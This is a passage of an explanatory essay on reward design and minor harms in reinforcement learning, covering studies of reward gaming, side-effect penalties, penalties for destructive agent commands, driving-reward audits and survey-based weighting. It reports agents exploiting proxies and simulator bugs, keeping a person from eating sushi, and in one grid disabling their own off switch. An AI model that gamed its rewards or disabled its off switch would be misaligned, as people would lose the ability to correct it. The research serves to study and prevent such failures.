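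### A wolf that ran into rocks

In 2021, a simulated wolf that killed itself instead of hunting sheep became famous on the Chinese web, where many people who posted about it saw their own burnout in it. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes the rules. The wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 point for running into a rock, and lost 0.1 points every second. After 20,000 training iterations, its designers found that it was getting worse at catching sheep. The wolf lost more points in a failed chase than in a crash, so it ran into the rock.

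Suppose a hunt lasts 20 seconds and succeeds with probability *p*. It loses 2 points for the time and gains 10 points if it succeeds, so its expected score is 10*p* − 2. An immediate crash scores −1. Hunting is therefore better only if

10*p* − 2 > −1,

which means that it has to succeed more than 10% of the time. A one-minute hunt would have to succeed more than half the time, and a hunt of 110 seconds is no better than a crash even if the wolf is certain to catch something.

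A beginner wolf that catches a sheep in 5% of its 20-second hunts scores better on average by crashing immediately. If practice would raise that rate to 50%, hunting would score 3 points on average and crashing would be a mistake, but a wolf that crashes immediately gets no practice.

One of the designers, who goes by Sdust, said in a video that the main problem was too little training. With more iterations, the wolf did learn to catch sheep. If that account is right, crashing was never the best policy, and the wolf just hadn't learned a better one. In Russell and Norvig's grid, however, heading for the nearest exit is the best policy when the step penalty is large enough, so longer training wouldn't help. Crashing would likewise be the wolf's best policy if the sheep were so fast that every hunt took two minutes.

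The designers could also have made the wolf's task easier to learn. If hitting the rock had carried a penalty of 5 points instead of 1, even a hopeless hunt would have scored better than a crash, as long as it lasted less than 50 seconds. Choosing such numbers well takes work. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Navigating Noisy Feedback* that training with rewards from a learned scoring model can be highly sensitive to settings such as the step penalty, and they suggest a form of potential-based shaping instead.

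### A skating bonus that replaced the game

Small rewards can distract an agent as much as small penalties do. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020) trained agents to play a video game in which two teams of three skate around an oval arena. A team has to carry the ball past a series of checkpoints before it can score. The agents earned a reward of 2 for each point they scored and 0.05 times the checkpoint's number for each checkpoint they passed.

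The developers also wanted the agents to skate on the walls, so they gave the ball carrier a reward that rose with its height on the wall, up to 0.003. The agents learned to collect this reward and stopped playing for points.

If an agent received the full 0.003 at every decision, it would need 667 decisions to earn as much as one point scored. But a goal ended the training episode, and the skating rewards with it. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless run of skating rewards is worth 0.3, while a point scored after 200 decisions is worth about 0.27, so a team that scores slowly would do better to stay on the wall.

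Once the agents had learned to score in the ordinary version of the game, an episode took about 15 seconds. At three decisions a second, a goal scored after 15 seconds would be worth about 1.3 at the start of the episode, far more than the skating. With these numbers, the bonus would trap only beginners, much as the rock trapped the wolf. But with a discount factor of 0.999, skating forever would be worth 3, and even an expert team would do best to do that.

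A reward for passing the ball failed in the same way. When the developers rewarded only checkpoints and goals, the agents learned to pass and to skate on the walls anyway, because both helped them win.

Penalties also caused problems. Each team lost points whenever the other team gained some. When this penalty equalled the opponents' reward, the agents played cautiously and never tried for goals worth several points. When it was half the reward, they balanced attack and defence. With no penalty, they soon learned to score such goals but were slower to learn to defend. The developers could vary the penalty to produce opponents of different difficulty.

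In an early version, agents trained with penalties eventually did nothing. This version let agents choose actions that were unavailable at the moment, such as throwing a ball they didn't have. Agents also lost points for events they hadn't caused, and they could wrongly associate those events with whatever they had just tried. The developers blocked the unavailable actions and considered this essential for successful training.

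### More capable agents

A more capable agent is more likely to escape traps like the wolf's, but it is also more likely to find a harmful policy that scores well. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this with nine flawed proxy objectives in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They trained neural networks on each proxy and measured the results by a "true" objective they had defined. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

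For five of the nine proxies, larger networks did worse on the true objective, and for four of these the decline was sudden. In one case, the network controlled a car that had to merge onto a busy motorway. The true objective included everyone's average travel time, which the proxy replaced with average speed. Smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, so its passengers never arrived. Suppose merging slows 20 other cars from 30 to 27 metres per second. If the merging car also travels at 27, the average speed is 27. If it stops on the slip road instead, the average is (20 × 30) ÷ 21, or about 28.6.

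Four of the nine proxies contained the right terms with the wrong weights. Larger networks did worse with only one of these, which penalized lane changes too lightly. They did not do worse with the other three, which gave too little weight to acceleration, to health in the epidemic, and to smooth movement in the Atari game. In the Atari game, however, longer training first raised the true score and then lowered it. These results are some evidence that wrong weights do more damage as agents improve, though this didn't happen every time. The result presumably also depends on how wrong each weight is.

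The insulin simulation shows how a small omitted cost can add up. The proxy measured only the patient's health risk, whereas the true objective was the patient's expected treatment cost. Pan and colleagues priced a unit of insulin at $0.32 and an emergency visit at $1,350, so about 4,200 units cost as much as one visit. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used so much more insulin that the total cost rose. Whether that is a failure depends on the patient, since someone who can afford the insulin may prefer the larger network's treatment.

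A bad proxy can be hard to spot by checking whether it rises and falls with the true objective. In most of the cases that Pan and his co-authors examined, the two were strongly correlated, even under policies that exploited the proxy.

### Rewards written by language models

Pan and colleagues deliberately introduced the flaws in their objectives. Language models can now write reward functions and revise them by trial and error, as human designers do. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, presents BIRD, a benchmark for comparing methods of doing this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. In most of the methods, it proposed eight reward functions, received a report on the policy each one produced, and tried again, for five rounds and 40 policies in total.

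Most of the reward functions were weighted sums, and the later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. This didn't bring the functions closer to the rewards that the test tasks' designers had written. On ten simple robot-arm tasks, the researchers compared the first and last rounds of four methods. The distance from the designers' reward fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten.

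A high score didn't guarantee acceptable behaviour either. A simulated robot that had to scratch a patient's itch earned at least 75% of the reward available under the designers' function, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The function does include terms for contact force, but the score is a sum over the 1,000 steps of an episode, so a brief spike may make little difference.

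In another set of tasks, a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl. Of 67 policies, nine earned more than 75% of the designers' reward, and raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. To check whether the training methods were to blame, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward. The problem was therefore the designers' reward function, which would reward such movements however an agent produced them.

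Two of the paper's authors were the only raters. Across all the tasks, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 for whether a robot had completed its task, but only 0.54 for naturalness. They hardly disagreed about the humanoids, which received the lowest naturalness score in 70 of 73 ratings. An odd gait isn't necessarily harmful, though, so these ratings are weaker evidence of danger than the measured force on the patient's arm.

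A person watching a video of the scratching robot might not notice that force, and a language model judging the video might miss it too. Some methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* use such a model to pick the best reward. On high-scoring policies, Claude Opus 5's ratings differed from the benchmark's scores by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters.

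### Penalizing changes to the world

Designers who can't list every harm could penalize the agent for changing the world in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent a reward at each step of

*r* − β × *d*(*s*; *s*′).

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the current state and *s*′ is the *baseline* state to compare it with. The *deviation measure d* quantifies how different the two states are, and β is the weight of the penalty. A bad choice of baseline or deviation measure can create new problems, as the researchers showed in small grid worlds.

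The most obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, but penalizing any departure from that state gives the agent a reason to stop people from changing things. In one of the grids, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. With the starting state as the baseline and either of the two better deviation measures, the agent took the sushi off the belt before the person could eat it. Without any penalty, it left the sushi alone most of the time.

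An alternative baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the agent no longer interferes. But this baseline caused another problem in a second grid, where the agent earned 50 points for rescuing a vase from a belt. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have fallen and broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation at every later step. With many versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its 50 points, and put the vase back so that it would break.

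Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its latest step. Each change then counts only once. The comparison has to include later states, because a vase placed on a conveyor belt doesn't break immediately.

The simplest deviation measure is how hard it is for the agent to get back to the baseline. Once the agent can't get back at all, the penalty is at its maximum, whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. In a third grid, the agent had to push a box out of its way. It couldn't fully undo either push, but one of them left the box permanently stuck in a corner. Since both pushes carried the same penalty, the agent took the shorter route and put the box in the corner.

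*Relative reachability* instead averages the loss of access over all *N* states of the world:

*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

The sum runs over every state *x*. *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can certainly get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it can't, and the discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach. Suppose pushing the box into the corner makes 60% of all states unreachable and pushing it aside makes 10% unreachable. The penalty for the first push is then 0.5β larger. If the safer route takes two more moves and each move loses a point, the safer route is better for any β above 4.

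In 2019, Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a related measure called *attainable utility*. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals it might have had. Both measures led to good behaviour in the sushi, vase and box grids when combined with the one-step baseline.

Neither measure removes the problem of weights. Relative reachability even limits how much some harms can count. Suppose a room has ten vases, each either intact or broken. Breaking the first makes half of all states unreachable (those in which it is intact), so *d* is 0.5. Breaking the second removes half of the rest and adds 0.25. The tenth adds only about 0.001, bringing the total to just under 1. These amounts are the same as in the example of Ibrahim Dagher's view about dust specks. An agent that has already done a lot of damage would receive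 almost no extra penalty for doing more.

The formula also gives every state equal weight, whether it differs from the next by a broken vase or an injured person. Krakovna and her co-authors suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps with help from human feedback, but someone would then have to judge again how much a broken vase matters compared with an injury.

The weight β also has to be right. With either of the inaction baselines, an agent that does nothing never incurs a penalty. If a task earns 50 points and unavoidably causes a total deviation of 0.5, doing nothing is best whenever β is above 100. The researchers tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, for each penalty and each grid, and kept the one that led to the best behaviour by a measure hidden from the agent. The agent took the sushi even with the best of these values, which makes the failures more convincing. The successes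 are less impressive because designers outside a test world have no such measure for choosing β.

In a fourth grid, the agent could disable its own off switch. With the do-nothing-from-the-start baseline, it did so when the penalty counted only losses of reachability or attainable utility, but not when the penalty also counted gains. However, penalizing gains can also discourage the agent from making the improvements people want.

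### Penalties for language-model agents

Companies that build agents from language models know some of the harms they want to prevent, such as repeatedly calling a customer or deleting files. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) penalize such actions directly during training. The usual method rewards only the outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all have the same score and the model learns nothing.

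Suppose four attempts at a task fail, and two of them lose a point for running a destructive command. Their scores are 0, 0, −1 and −1, which average −0.5, so training discourages the command even though no attempt solved the task. But an attempt that did nothing would also score 0, and training would reinforce it as strongly as the failed attempts that avoided the command.

Li and Shi tested the penalty on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. They used a fairly small model with four billion parameters and averaged the results over five training runs.

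| Average result | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell by more than 80%, and the model didn't become passive. The difference in tasks solved was within the variation between runs. But the model solved so few tasks that five runs aren't enough to rule out that the penalty halved the number it solved.

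On simpler tasks in system administration and customer service, models succeeded often enough for their success rate to be checked. Models trained only on the outcome broke rules in nearly every episode, for instance by changing a file without reading it first. With the full method, almost every episode was free of violations, and the models still solved most tasks.

A separate experiment trained a larger model with a penalty but no outcome reward. The model had to prove theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and it lost points for each step that produced an error. Its success rate fell to zero in all three runs. This inaction trap differs from the wolf's because not attempting a proof is the best policy when only errors count, so more training can't help.

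Li and Shi derive four rules for designing such penalties:

1. Penalize specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main incentive, and never train on a penalty alone.
3. Pair each penalty with a reward for the corresponding good action.
4. Make sure the model sometimes performs the good action early in training, and that it can't earn the reward by a trick.

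The first rule guards against inaction because a model penalized for unproductive steps can avoid the penalty by taking no steps. A time penalty like the wolf's is slightly different, since the wolf couldn't avoid it by standing still but could by ending the game. But if a customer is waiting on the phone, delay is a real harm, and a designer who strictly follows the first rule has to account for it in some other way.

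The fourth rule matters because training can't reinforce a behavior that never occurs. In one task, the model had to read an access file and request permission before it could change a protected document. It never did so by chance, so the reward for reading the file had no effect. After the researchers added a single demonstration, the model learned to solve the task every time.

Rules that have little to do with the task can also lead to inaction. In a simulation of airline customer service, a penalty for acting without confirmation taught the model to avoid risky actions altogether. Rules taken from the airline's policy didn't have this effect, but training with them never did better on average than training on the outcome alone. A program could check whether a change to a booking was allowed, but not whether it was the change the customer wanted.

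We can learn little about exchange rates from these results, because Li and Shi chose rules that a model can follow while still solving the task. A taxi may have to choose between a jolt and a slightly higher risk of a crash. Li and Shi also identified the rules by hand, and they haven't tested the method on live telephone calls, the use they developed it for.

Li works for Pine AI, which has a commercial interest in a method like this because its assistant makes telephone calls and handles customer service for users. According to the paper, a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 did the planning, programming, experiments and writing, while the two authors directed and reviewed its work by voice.

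### What small test worlds can show

In a small enough world, researchers can calculate the best policy and compare it with what the agent learned. This lets them tell a bad objective from unfinished training, which is much harder with a large language model. They also know how they want the agent to behave, so they can measure a harm that its objective leaves out. A single example, such as an agent that keeps a person from eating a plate of sushi to avoid a penalty for side effects, is enough to refute the claim that such penalties never make an agent interfere with people.

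The sizes of these penalties and rewards don't carry over to other tasks, because their effect depends on the rest of the objective and on how well the agent already performs the task. A reward of 0.003 was too large for wall skating in Roller Champions, but that is no guide to the right penalty for a jolt in a taxi. Li and Shi therefore expect their principles, rather than their figures, to hold for real telephone calls.

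Some methods also rely on the world being small. Krakovna and colleagues calculated how easily the agent could get from every state to every other, and they used a perfect simulation of what would happen if it did nothing. A world with just 300 objects that can each be intact or broken has about 10⁹⁰ states, far too many for such calculations. Doing nothing isn't always harmless either. In their example, a car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing. Since the crash would spill the coffee anyway, the agent wouldn't lose points for spilling it.

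Simulators also have faults. In the Atari game, Pan and his co-authors rewarded some agents for surviving without shooting, and a few found a bug that held their plane still at the start of the level while the game continued. Because these agents survived by exploiting the bug, their scores don't measure how well an agent would fly without it.

Results can also vary by chance between identical runs. In a trial run by Li and Shi, a model seemed to learn 2.4 times as fast when it also received rewards for partial progress on a proof. When they repeated the run with the same settings, it learned more slowly than without those rewards. With five runs for each setting, the advantage shrank to about 1.6 times.

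## Studies of how people choose and judge the weights

An experiment with a trained agent can show that the weights in its objective were wrong, but it rarely shows why someone chose them. To find out, researchers have examined published reward functions and watched designers at work.

### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten closely, but only one of these fully described its task, so they relied mostly on writing to the authors. For each reward function, they compared the returns when the car reaches its destination, when it drives well until it crashes halfway, and when it stays parked. Collisions were impossible in one of the ten tasks, so they scored the other nine.

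Nearly anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it on a drive that is certain to end in a crash, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the drive a higher return. The first three rows of the table show examples. Only the reward functions in the last two rows gave parking the higher return.

| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, rewarded for distance | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
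| Town driving, rewarded for speed | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Town driving, penalized for missing a target speed | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| Crossing an intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Driving among pedestrians | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |

In the first task, the car earned a point for every metre of progress and lost 0.00002 points for a crash that wrecked it, the same amount it earned for moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. A car that crashed also lost the second half of the trip, but half a trip still scored better than none. In the second task, the car lost 100 points for hitting a pedestrian but earned 60 points every tenth of a second while driving at 60 km/h. In the third, a parked car lost points every second for not moving at the target speed, and over six minutes these losses added up to far more than the 50-point penalty for a crash.

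One of the seven came from a racing video game, which Knox and his co-authors say nobody should judge by real-world safety standards. They also had to assume some trip lengths and speeds, though they expect other assumptions would lead to the same conclusions.

Thirteen of the 19 papers used objectives that rewarded habits, such as staying in the middle of the lane or steering straight, as well as outcomes. One objective penalized changing lanes, which could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

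### How many crashes an objective accepts

A reward function can rank parking above a certain crash and still accept far too much risk. Knox and colleagues measure this with the indifference point. Suppose a drive succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. Driving and parking are equally good when

*G*(parked) = *p* × *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crash).

Writing the left side as *p* × *G*(parked) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(parked) and rearranging gives

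*p*/(1 − *p*) = [*G*(parked) − *G*(crash)] / [*G*(success) − *G*(parked)].

The left side is the number of successful drives per crash. The right side is the loss from crashing instead of parking, divided by the gain from driving successfully instead of parking.

In the paper's example, a crash scores −10, parking −5 and success 10. Driving has the same average score as parking when there is one success for every three crashes (5/15), or *p* = 0.25. If a full trip is 1 km long, the car covers a third of a kilometre on successful trips for each crash, plus half a kilometre on the trip that ends in the crash, for a total of 0.83 km per collision.

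For the intersection in the table, the ratio is 9.1/1.8, or about five safe crossings per crash. The crossing is only 20 metres long, so this comes to 0.11 km per collision. The ratio is this low partly because the objective deducts 0.01 points per time step for delay. Without that penalty, parking would score 0, success 1 and a crash −10, and the objective would require ten safe crossings per crash. Counting delay, a minor harm, therefore roughly halves the number of safe crossings required per crash.

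Of the nine reward functions, the one for the car among pedestrians was the most cautious, with an indifference point of 1.02 km per collision. (The paper prints the return for the car's crash as −515.71, but the formula gives −2,342, which produces the 1.02 km figure.) Knox and his co-authors estimate that drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States crash about 2,000 times less often than once per 1.02 km, based on that age group's collision rate multiplied by 37 to account for alcohol.

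The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the human figures cover collisions reported to the police and this car moved at walking pace. Its crash penalty also rises with the square of its speed. But even for a collision at 50 km/h, with everything else unchanged, the indifference point would be about one collision per 87 km, more than 20 times the crash rate of the drunk teenagers.

### Would a heavier crash penalty stop the car from learning?

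Engineers might defend a light crash penalty on practical grounds. If the penalty is heavy, a beginner that crashes often may correctly learn not to move and so get no practice, like the wolf that ran into rocks. At the intersection, a car that crashes on half its attempts scores higher by driving than by parking only if the penalty is less than 2.7 points. Limiting the acceptable rate to one crash per million crossings would require a penalty of about 1.8 million points.

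Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or treat the lighter penalty as temporary reward shaping. The crash penalty would start small and rise to its true value as the car improved. They reason that the penalty that keeps a learner moving depends on its skill, but the risk people will accept on the road doesn't. If a fully trained car still scores better under the true penalty by staying parked, it isn't safe enough to drive. They did not test this strategy, and they leave it to future work to show that a system can learn from such rewards.

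Eight of the research teams told Knox and his co-authors how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error, adjusting the weights or the list of things to measure until the agent behaved satisfactorily. This could explain the low crash penalties, because a team can stop adjusting once the car drives well in the simulator, without calculating how many crashes its weights make acceptable. But an audit of finished reward functions can't show whether the designers overlooked this calculation or skipped it because their cars would never leave the simulator.

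### Thirty experts and four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people to think aloud for an hour while designing rewards. The participants, most of them doctoral students, had research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The language model in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also revised its rewards this way.

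The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was hungry at any step unless it had just eaten, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. At every step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its goal was to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

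The simplest correct reward function gave 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step. All the available algorithms could learn from it, yet almost every participant added other rewards. Booth and her co-authors then calculated the best policy for each of the 30 submitted reward functions. The intended behaviour resulted from 25 of them when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but from only 14 when they were in opposite corners.

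Most participants judged how good each situation was and gave it a matching number. One chose 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of situations looks sensible.

Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance in the smaller of the two grids used. On a trip that goes well, the agent earns 0.3 for each of the nine steps to the food, then 1 for each of about ten steps of eating before it gets thirsty, and loses 1 for each of the nine steps back. That adds up to 3.7 points in 28 steps. If it stays at the water for all 28 steps instead, it earns 8.4.

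Of the participants, 83% judged situations one at a time like this, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant noticed the problem, saying that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea because the agent would stay at the water to collect it instead of looking for food. The same participant still submitted a reward of 0.5 for that situation, and when the food and water were in opposite corners, the agent's best policy was to stay hungry.

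The participants knew exactly what the agent was supposed to do, so unclear values or moral disagreement can't explain these mistakes. The evidence that judging single situations caused the mistakes is weaker, because it comes from interpreting what people said. At least nine of the participants who judged single situations submitted a reward function that worked in every layout.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

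Trial and error can also fit a reward function too closely to the algorithm used to test it, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout, 15 had earlier tried one that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward function that kept the agent free of hunger for about 28 steps per episode with one of these algorithms, and submitted one that did so for only 0.2 steps.

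That case is extreme. The researchers counted any shortfall of more than 20,000 steps over 5,000 training episodes, an average of only four steps per episode, so some of the fifteen may have lost little.

Their larger computer experiment provides stronger evidence. They tested 5,196 combinations of the four rewards and ranked them by how long the agent avoided hunger during training. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). A team that picks its weights by watching one agent learn may therefore be fitting them to that agent's settings.

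Weights don't always have to be precise. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) simulated people using their arms to operate a device. When effort carried no penalty, the weight on distance from the target could vary a thousandfold with hardly any difference in the results. But if the penalty for effort was too large, the simulated person failed at the task, and the threshold depended on the model of effort.

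### Help with eight weights

A tool might help designers who struggle to see what their weights imply. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested one with 11 practitioners who held advanced degrees and used reinforcement learning in their work. The practitioners had to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. These included weights for fuel-burning engines, tilting, crashing and landing safely.

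Each participant watched 15 pairs of video clips and saw which landing in each pair an expert preferred. As they changed the weights, both groups could see the return of every clip and check whether the preferred one scored higher. Six of the 11 also saw the *trajectory alignment coefficient*, a single score for how well the weights matched the expert's preferences. If there are no ties, it is

(pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / (all pairs).

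For example, weights that agree with the expert on 12 pairs and disagree on three score 0.6. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights and measured how often the agents landed on the pad.

| Average result | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Landings on the pad | 20% | 63% |
| Changes to the weights | 50 | 44 |

Participants who saw the score also rated their mental workload about 30% lower. The difference in landings was barely statistically significant, on a test that checked only for an improvement. The standard error for the group without the score was 20 percentage points. With five people, that is possible only if one had a success rate near 100% and the other four were near zero. If one more person in that group had succeeded, its average would have doubled.

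The score contained almost no new information, because participants without it could have counted the agreements themselves. Its benefit suggests that part of the difficulty is keeping track of what eight weights imply for many landings at once. But even with the score, participants' weights did worse than the simulation's standard reward, which led to a landing on the pad every time. The method also takes as given the preferences of the expert, who was one of the researchers, so the study can't show whether those preferences were the right ones.

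### What people say they would pay

Preferences about jolts and injuries would have to come from the public, and Shi and Knox propose to fit weights to people's choices between hypothetical cases. That works only if people's answers change with the numbers in the questions. Economists have studied this using *contingent valuation*, in which people say how much they would pay for something that isn't sold, such as a cleaner lake.

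In 1993, a team led by William Desvousges asked visitors to two shopping malls what they would pay to prevent migratory birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. Each questionnaire mentioned 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, but the amounts people offered hardly differed. This is known as *insensitivity to scope*. In the same year, a team led by Peter Diamond found no significant difference in what people would pay to protect wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres.

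If people offer $80 whether there are 2,000 birds or 200,000, a designer who divides the $80 by the number of birds gets 4 cents per bird from one survey and 0.04 cents from the other. The same would happen with jolts, so the designer could change the weight a hundredfold by changing the number in the question.

People may respond just as weakly to the price. One version of the bird survey asked people whether they would pay a fixed amount, and the share who said yes was close to 30% at both $250 and $1,000. Dropping the $1,000 question cut the estimated average to 48% of its original value in one case and to 34% in another.

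Defenders of contingent valuation say that critics have generalised from a few bad surveys. According to *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, more than 30 tests besides those by the oil company Exxon and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman have asked separate groups of people to value different quantities. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* concedes that surveys can produce answers that are insensitive to quantity, but disputes whether they generally do. Both sides have had more than a scientific interest in the outcome, because such surveys can help set the damages a polluter pays.

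The way the questions are asked may also affect the answers. *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999) compared how much people would pay for a group of species with how much they would pay for only some of them. People offered significantly more for the larger group when separate sets of people answered the two questions, but not when the same people answered both. This surprised the researchers, since someone who sees both questions can easily make the answers consistent.

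In 2015, Desvousges and two colleagues published an adding-up test, which checks whether the amounts people would pay for the parts of a programme add up to what they would pay for the whole. Whitehead (2024) accepts that his first criticism of the test contained a mistake, but maintains that correcting it doesn't change his conclusions.

Answers that are insensitive to the number of birds aren't necessarily irrational. Someone may believe that each additional bird matters less than the one before, as in Ibrahim Dagher's view of dust specks. If so, the survey has measured her values correctly, and the designer would be wrong to divide her answer by the number of birds and use the result as a fixed weight. But someone who pictures one oily bird and ignores the number would give the same answers, so the designer can't tell from the survey which kind of person gave them.

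### Many minor ailments or a few grave ones

Health economists can avoid using money with the *person trade-off*. They ask how many people cured of a minor ailment would be as good as a given number cured of a grave one, and the answer gives an exchange rate between the two ailments.

Someone's answer in a person trade-off can conflict with the rate calculated from her ratings of each ailment. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health, she rates life with frequent headaches at 0.99 and life with severe lung disease at 0.5. Curing the headaches gains 0.01 and curing the lung disease gains 0.5, so adding up the gains makes 50 headache cures equal to one lung cure. If she says in the person trade-off that it would take 5,000, she may have misjudged one of the ratings, or she may think that gains to people who are badly off deserve extra weight. Experts disagreed about much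 the same thing when they argued over Oregon's list of treatments.

She might also say that no number of headache cures would be enough. A designer can't turn that answer into a finite weight. She may hold a considered view like Dorsey's, or she may be no better at imagining 5,000 people with headaches than 200,000 birds. Asking her about several numbers, and about a chain of ailments like Norcross's, would help show which is true.

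### Adding up or bargaining

People may also object to adding the terms together, as well as to the weights. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compared the sum with the *Nash product*, a rule from bargaining theory that multiplies the groups' benefits together. In one example, three groups of equal size will save money on medical visits, and participants pick the best compromise.

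| Proposal | Savings for each group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51, $1, $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the highest sum and the third has the highest product. Across 18 such conflicts, presented in several settings, people who saw only the text chose the proposal with the highest product in 116 of 216 answers and the one with the highest sum in 37. When people also saw charts of the numbers, they chose the highest-product proposal in between 145 and 165 of 216 answers. They still often chose it when the chart showed each proposal's total as an area, which should have helped the highest-sum proposal.

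When both rules agreed on the best proposal, however, participants without charts picked it in only 56 of 132 answers, not much better than guessing among three proposals. Some evidently found the numbers hard to follow. The wording may also have influenced the result, since "compromise" suggests that everyone should get something. All the participants were adults in the United States, and they compared benefits for three groups but never weighed a huge number of slight harms against one grave harm.

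Preferring the product is consistent with adding up benefits, because multiplying the benefits ranks proposals in the same order as adding their logarithms. In that sum, each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. Cutting one group's savings from $51 to $1 lowers the sum by ln 51, or 3.93, while raising another group's savings from $51 to $101 increases it by 0.68. Six such gains therefore outweigh the loss, whereas with ordinary addition a single gain would cancel it exactly. The bargaining rule changes how many small gains it takes to outweigh a large loss, but enough of them still can.

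The Nash product's ranking also depends on where the scale starts. If every group already saved $100 under an earlier policy and the designer counted that money too, the second proposal would give savings of $101, $201 and $201, and the third would give $151 to each group. The products would then be about 4.1 million and 3.4 million, so the Nash product would favour the second proposal, as the sum does. Adding $100 to everyone's savings never changes which proposal has the largest sum, so a designer who switches from the sum to the Nash product has to justify the choice of zero.

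## Minor harms in deployed systems

A bad exchange rate does little damage in a survey or a simulation, but the operators of social media feeds, chatbots and test cars have applied theirs to real people. Some of their documents show how they treated a minor harm and what they later changed.

### Likes and reports on X

Twitter wrote in 2023 that its software had to pick a handful of posts for each user's feed from about 500 million a day. At the end of that March, the company, now called X, published the weights it used. No major platform had done so before, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

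For each post, a model predicts how likely a particular viewer is to like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals near the top. The minor harm is the annoyance of seeing an unwanted post. The sum includes it as the probability that the viewer will ask to see less of that kind of post, or mute, block or report the author.

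The table shows some of the weights at three dates. The 2023 figures appear in a table by PostEverywhere, a social media vendor that cites Twitter's own file. Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm* explains that a single prediction with a weight of −74 covered "show less often", mutes and blocks. The August 2026 figures come from *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), for which the marketing agency Foreground Digital copied them from X's public code. The last column comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, in which a user, Mick, interprets a release from after 24 November 2026 with the help of the chatbot Claude.

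| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5, or 20 between mutual followers | 20 between mutual followers |
| "Show less often" or "not interested" | −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
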